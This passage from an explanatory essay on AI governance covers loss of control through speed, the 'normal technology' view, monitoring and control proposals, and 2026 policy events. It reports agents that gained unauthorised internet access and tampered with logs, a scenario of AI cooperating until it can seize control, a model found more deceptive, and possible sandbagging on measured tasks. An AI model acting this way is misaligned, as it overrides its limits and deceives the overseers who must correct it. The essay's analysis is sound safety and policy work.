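The second row comes closest to testing the central premise, that people lose influence when they are needed less. A fall in labour's share of income would show only that people were needed less. To test whether they also lost influence, researchers would have to compare countries where the share fell a lot with similar countries where it fell less, and see whether voters in the first group lost more political disputes. No country's labour share has yet fallen far enough for this comparison.

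Changes in how individuals use AI may appear sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations for signs that people come away with a distorted view of reality or judgements that are not really their own. It treats ordinary reliance on advice as harmless in itself, and individual disempowerment as less permanent than structural disempowerment. An increase in these signs would still be a warning, because voters and company directors who cannot judge AI output for themselves would struggle to notice when they should overrule it.

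## Whether a slower transition can be kept under control

Gradual disempowerment would leave people plenty of time but take away their means of using it. An older worry is that people will keep those means and run out of time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) sets this out in four premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction):

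1. Advances in AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people do not keep choosing the future, it will probably be bad for them.

AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 21 metres before braking at 50 km/h and 42 metres at 100 km/h. If a fallen tree lies 40 metres ahead, the faster car hits it however good its brakes are.

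The first premise covers several kinds of speed. Trading programs already act far faster than the traders they replaced, and METR's measurements show that AI itself is improving quickly. There is much less evidence that AI is speeding up other technologies or society as a whole.

The second premise holds only if people's ability to respond doesn't speed up too. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. People can also decide in advance what machines should do, as exchanges do with automatic trading halts, but only for dangers they have foreseen. This also weakens the third premise, because people can set limits in advance on decisions that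 are too fast for them to make themselves.

The fourth premise matters for predicting disaster, but people could lose control even if it is false. AI Impacts lists the objection that a civilisation may not need much deliberate steering to survive. For example, nobody planned the industrial revolution, and humanity came through it. But people corrected many small parts of it by redesigning machines, suing employers and changing laws, and those corrections took decades.

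Another objection is that the argument would justify alarm about many technologies, including some that never seemed worrying. The argument is therefore a poor basis for predicting catastrophe. It is more useful for finding where control is likely to fail, which is wherever AI speeds up a danger but the defence still has to wait for factories, trained staff or courts.

### Why a slower pace might be enough

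If a lack of time causes loss of control, more time should help prevent it. People who expect a gradual transition to be manageable usually argue that small failures will come first, so people can learn what to fix; that safeguards tested on weaker systems will also work on stronger ones; that institutions will have time to adapt; and that AI will help people supervise other AI.

All four depend on learning, because small steps are not safer in themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single leap to highly capable AI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe. If developers instead reach the same capability in 100 steps with a 1% risk each, the total risk is 63%. If they learn enough from each step to keep the risk of the next to 0.1%, the total falls to under 10%.

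### AI as a normal technology

The most detailed case that people can stay in control is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that it may transform the world, but that people will adopt it gradually and can govern it as a tool.

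Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades. A better AI method changes little until companies have built products with it and other organisations have learned to use them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played against itself and within hours was better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people and companies could expand only a little in each round.

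Organisations also need time to change how they work. Much of what their staff know is not written down, so AI can't learn it by reading, and each organisation may have to adapt separately. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, partly because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that AI's effects will arrive gradually even if progress in laboratories speeds up without limit.

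A slow pace would not guarantee control, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about power. In the scenario they want to prevent, AI systems gain power as their capabilities grow, and people then lose control of them. Researchers who expect superintelligence mostly try to align systems that they assume will be powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

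They see little promise in leaving safety decisions to the AI or in having a person approve every action. The approver tends to become a rubber stamp, or the company loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer methods in between:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- access only to the data and tools that a task requires
- actions that people can reverse
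- simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones

When a system has to react faster than people can, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast work and people keep control of the overall system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human jobs.

Companies might skip such controls to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition has long led companies to neglect safety, as it did in steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, and that regulation can stop this by making companies bear the cost of poor safety. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and later closed. Social media turned out differently, because researchers could not easily trace harm to particular algorithms and regulators were slow to act.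 Competition between AI-run companies could resemble social media more than self-driving cars, since the damage in Critch's scenarios comes from many companies at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They argue that an organisation will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. For example, if someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before it could run a factory. They treat deliberate deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can study by looking inside the model.

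The essay leaves out military AI. This is a serious gap in a general argument that the transition can be managed, because secrecy can hide failures and rival states may feel unable to slow down.

### Organisational change and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly AI transforms society.

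Kapoor and colleagues place this view between two others. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's strongest critics share that expectation and so want to slow AI down. Other people recognise the obstacles but want to protect existing institutions from change. In medicine, for example, executives may promise that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

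The 2025 essay argues that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The 2026 essay calls for "dramatic institutional change". The two positions are compatible, but in the second, success depends on reforms that institutions have not yet made.

Both essays emphasise resilience, the ability of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) favour resilience over restricting access to powerful models. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time. Restrictions also rely on a single barrier, which could fail if someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

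Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of computer security as a precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws and repaired software faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have come to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

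The same essay concedes that slow adoption by organisations offers no protection from criminals, because an attacker can use a new AI capability without reorganising a company first. It also concedes that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation from many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on this underwhelming. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that the wider debate has produced ambitious plans for building and aligning AI but little about preparing society for it.

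Resilience and caution can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI, including openly released models, because it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology and gives defenders good tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Governments could stop further releases, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

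### Warnings that people get used to

The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the claim that small failures will come first. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be completing security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The failure was serious but recoverable, and it gave developers specific problems to fix.

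People do not always act on such warnings. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after several flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the "normalization of deviance". Something similar could happen with AI if agents regularly exceed their permissions and little harm follows. Warnings can also come too late. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that if highly capable AI follows soon after the first serious incidents, research and policy will have little time to respond.

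The lessons may not carry over to stronger systems either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI must first prove itself on unimportant tasks. Such trials are good at exposing an AI that misunderstands instructions, but less good at exposing one that behaves well because it recognises a test, as in Christiano's scenario of systems that cooperate until they have a good chance of seizing control. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that the problem of using AI reliably to supervise other AI is still unsolved. AI supervision probably catches many ordinary errors, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a system trying to avoid detection.

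### Dependence that builds up quietly

Time also helps less if people become dependent on AI while they learn about it. Suppose a water company automates its control room and stops replacing operators who leave. If a tenth of them leave each year, fewer than half remain after seven years. The company could then no longer run the system by hand for long, even though there was no accident and no one decided to give up control. If new operators need three years of training, the company can no longer turn off the automation in an emergency.

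Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of poor supervision to discourage companies from handing over too much control. This is plausible where mistakes are frequent and expensive, but less so where the automation almost never fails, because trained staff then look like an unnecessary cost. The water company could avoid the problem by keeping a minimum number of operators and having them run the system by hand several times a year, but it would have to pay for this every year, including years with no visible benefit.

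Chan and colleagues see the same danger in AI research. As researchers leave more of the work to AI, they have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them.

### Whether a small lead could become decisive

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a gradual transition might offer little protection against one group taking over, although people often suppose that it would prevent this because the group's rivals would never be far behind. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let a group take over the world, whether or not it chooses to.

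Daniel Kokotajlo began with Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He judged that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times, about four months. An AI company might hold such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, and Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

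In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose an industry makes 100 advances a year and one company is a year ahead, so it has 100 advances that its rivals lack. If everyone starts to work ten times as fast and the company still has 100 secret advances, its rivals can catch up in about five weeks. The company would need 1,000 secret advances to stay a year ahead.

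The lead that would be decisive also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the company has a thirtieth of the lead it needs both before and after the speed-up. Rapid progress by everyone therefore does not make a small lead decisive.

A lead could still grow if one project produced much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo suggests in a review that a company responsible for 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Secrets might also be easier to keep for long enough, because leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of a government by lobbying rather than fighting.

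The correction supports the gradualist view as long as research is spread across many organisations. That condition is easier to check than a forecast of who will win. If a few companies stopped publishing and selling their best work while their internal progress sped up, rivals would be providing less and less protection.

### Fast laboratories in a calm economy

In the normal-technology view, benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, so faster progress in laboratories is not dangerous in itself. But laboratories are among the heaviest users of their own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal ones taking part in a test, so they could do harm before any outside organisation adopted them.

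AI laboratories could therefore change dramatically while the rest of the economy looks normal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up almost all of it. This change would barely show up in statistics on employment and economic growth, or in the rate at which businesses adopt AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend watching.

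Automated research might also shorten the delays they rely on. AEI's *The Coming Acceleration* argues that self-improving AI could spread within years, while steam, electricity and the internet took decades. Spreading that fast would require AI to do some of the adapting itself, for example by learning a company's undocumented routines from its staff. AI would have more trouble speeding up a clinical trial or persuading patients to trust the result.

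How soon laboratories could reach that point depends partly on whether AI can do research that has no clear right answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Both results are consistent with AI that can speed up much of a laboratory's work but still needs people to choose what is worth doing.

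### A law that takes 18 months to start

How quickly institutions have to act depends on how far AI advances while they prepare. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a law took effect 18 months after it passed, task length would have doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could do 27-hour tasks when the law passed, its successors could do 864-hour tasks by the time it took effect, which is about five months of full-time work for a person.

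The result depends heavily on the trend. Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time has been about three months since 2024, down from seven months before that.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 18 months | Growth if a year of debate comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 20-fold |
| 3.6 months | 32-fold | 320-fold |
| 3 months | 64-fold | 1,000-fold |

The calculation of a 32-fold increase mainly shows which kinds of law will become outdated. A law that names particular tests or fixes a capability threshold may be out of date by the time it takes effect. A duty to report serious incidents, or to keep a working way of shutting a system down, can still make sense after five doublings. The increase does not mean that AI will be 32 times as dangerous or have 32 times the effect on the economy.

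Similarly, Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a review, such as AI that can complete multi-week software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in under six months. A government that had just finished its annual review when this growth began could miss the change until its next review, about six months after AI reached the 80-hour mark.

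### What the US government and OpenAI did in 2026

In June, the US government showed that it could act faster than legislation can pass. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a presidential order that created a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licences. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice.

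The Commerce Department stopped two models for 19 days while AI progress was fast, which supports the claim that institutions can act in time. It was a mild test of whether people can still reverse their use of AI, because customers could turn to older models or to other companies, and doing without all such models would have been much harder.

The government acted quickly because it relied on existing powers and broad discretion. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order could form the basis of a workable system but criticises the government for not making it mandatory. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry even longed for the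 previous administration's style of regulation. In October, the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered and could not easily tell whether officials were controlling a danger or favouring a company.

The same approach would work less well on openly released models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls have to apply at other points. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) adds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models.

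OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence that testing works. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed to meet company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found these problems before release and gave up a flagship product because of them, despite strong competition.

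But OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself. A company in worse financial trouble might have decided differently, and the law might not have stopped it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after news of the decision. The episode shows that a company can act on a warning it recognises, but not that the tests would catch a model that hid the same faults better.

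Congress has been slower. By early December it had three major proposals before it, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
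| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Given the 32-fold figure, that delay is a practical problem. Approval before release also leaves a gap, because a company may already have used the model internally to build the next one.

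So far, the government and OpenAI have responded to danger within weeks when one official body or company could decide alone. Rules that bind everyone and survive a change of leadership have taken much longer. The gradualists' claim that institutions have time holds only if institutions can make such rules before a danger arises that no single decision can stop.

### Visibility, speed limits and preparation

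In September, Chan and colleagues made the most detailed proposals for keeping the transition under control. The 21 co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies the proposed rules would affect. They argue that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking.

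Chan and colleagues first want governments to see what is happening inside AI companies. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or do not specify what companies must measure. They suggest that companies send governments and independent auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how spending is divided between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Companies would also report incidents involving internal systems and explain how they decide to use those systems more widely. Governments could go further and require outside evaluation before a company uses a new model internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants.

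The second group of measures would let governments control the pace. Governments might require companies to meet safety conditions before continuing, such as reliable monitoring of their automated research, or cap how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without stopping the rest. Companies could test risky systems on networks with no outside connection, which might have made the Hugging Face break-in much harder. Countries would need ways to check one another's compliance, and could rehearse crises in war games.

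To prepare society, Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international conflict and loss of control. They also want governments to use AI safely to speed up their work, while making sure that government AI follows the law. Citizens and civil society groups would get access to AI that can detect and challenge abuses. Such access, like better medical defences against biological attacks, overlaps with the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan want.

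### Objections to the proposals

Limits on speed are the most controversial part. Suppose a rule allowed the length of tasks that a company's AI can complete to double only once every six months. Over 18 months, that length would grow 8-fold instead of 32-fold, so inspectors would have more time to examine each generation. But a foreign rival that kept the old pace would be about seven months ahead by then. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the measured tasks, or improve them in ways the measure missed.

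An international agreement would reduce the problem of rivals. In a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Kokotajlo discusses *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China become highly transparent about AI research so that neither feels forced to race. The plan relies on each government believing what the other reveals, and a hidden data centre or an unreported improvement in algorithms could destroy that trust.

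Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. The Commerce Department's action in June makes such abuse a practical concern, whatever the department's motives, because outsiders still could not read the framework months later. A slower transition would also postpone benefits such as new medicines.

Kapoor and Narayanan published more general objections to restrictions before these proposals appeared. They demand stronger justification for a measure that acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A speed limit would act on predicted harm. The second objection applies when a criminal misuses a company's model, but much less when the company's own agents escape its control, because the company is then the source of the danger. Congress could meet the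 third objection by passing the limit as an ordinary law, but that would bring back the delay.

They also warn that restrictions tend to grow. As training becomes cheaper, more companies and eventually individuals could build powerful models, and a rule that at first covered a few laboratories might have to cover all of them. This is a strong argument against relying on speed limits permanently, but a weaker one against temporarily limiting the few companies that can automate research on a large scale, especially if governments use the time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

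Reporting requirements face less opposition, because they help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But the most useful information may also help competitors, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment for that reason. Inspectors bound by confidentiality could see this information without publishing it, but they would need enough expertise to judge it and would compete for staff with the companies they inspect.
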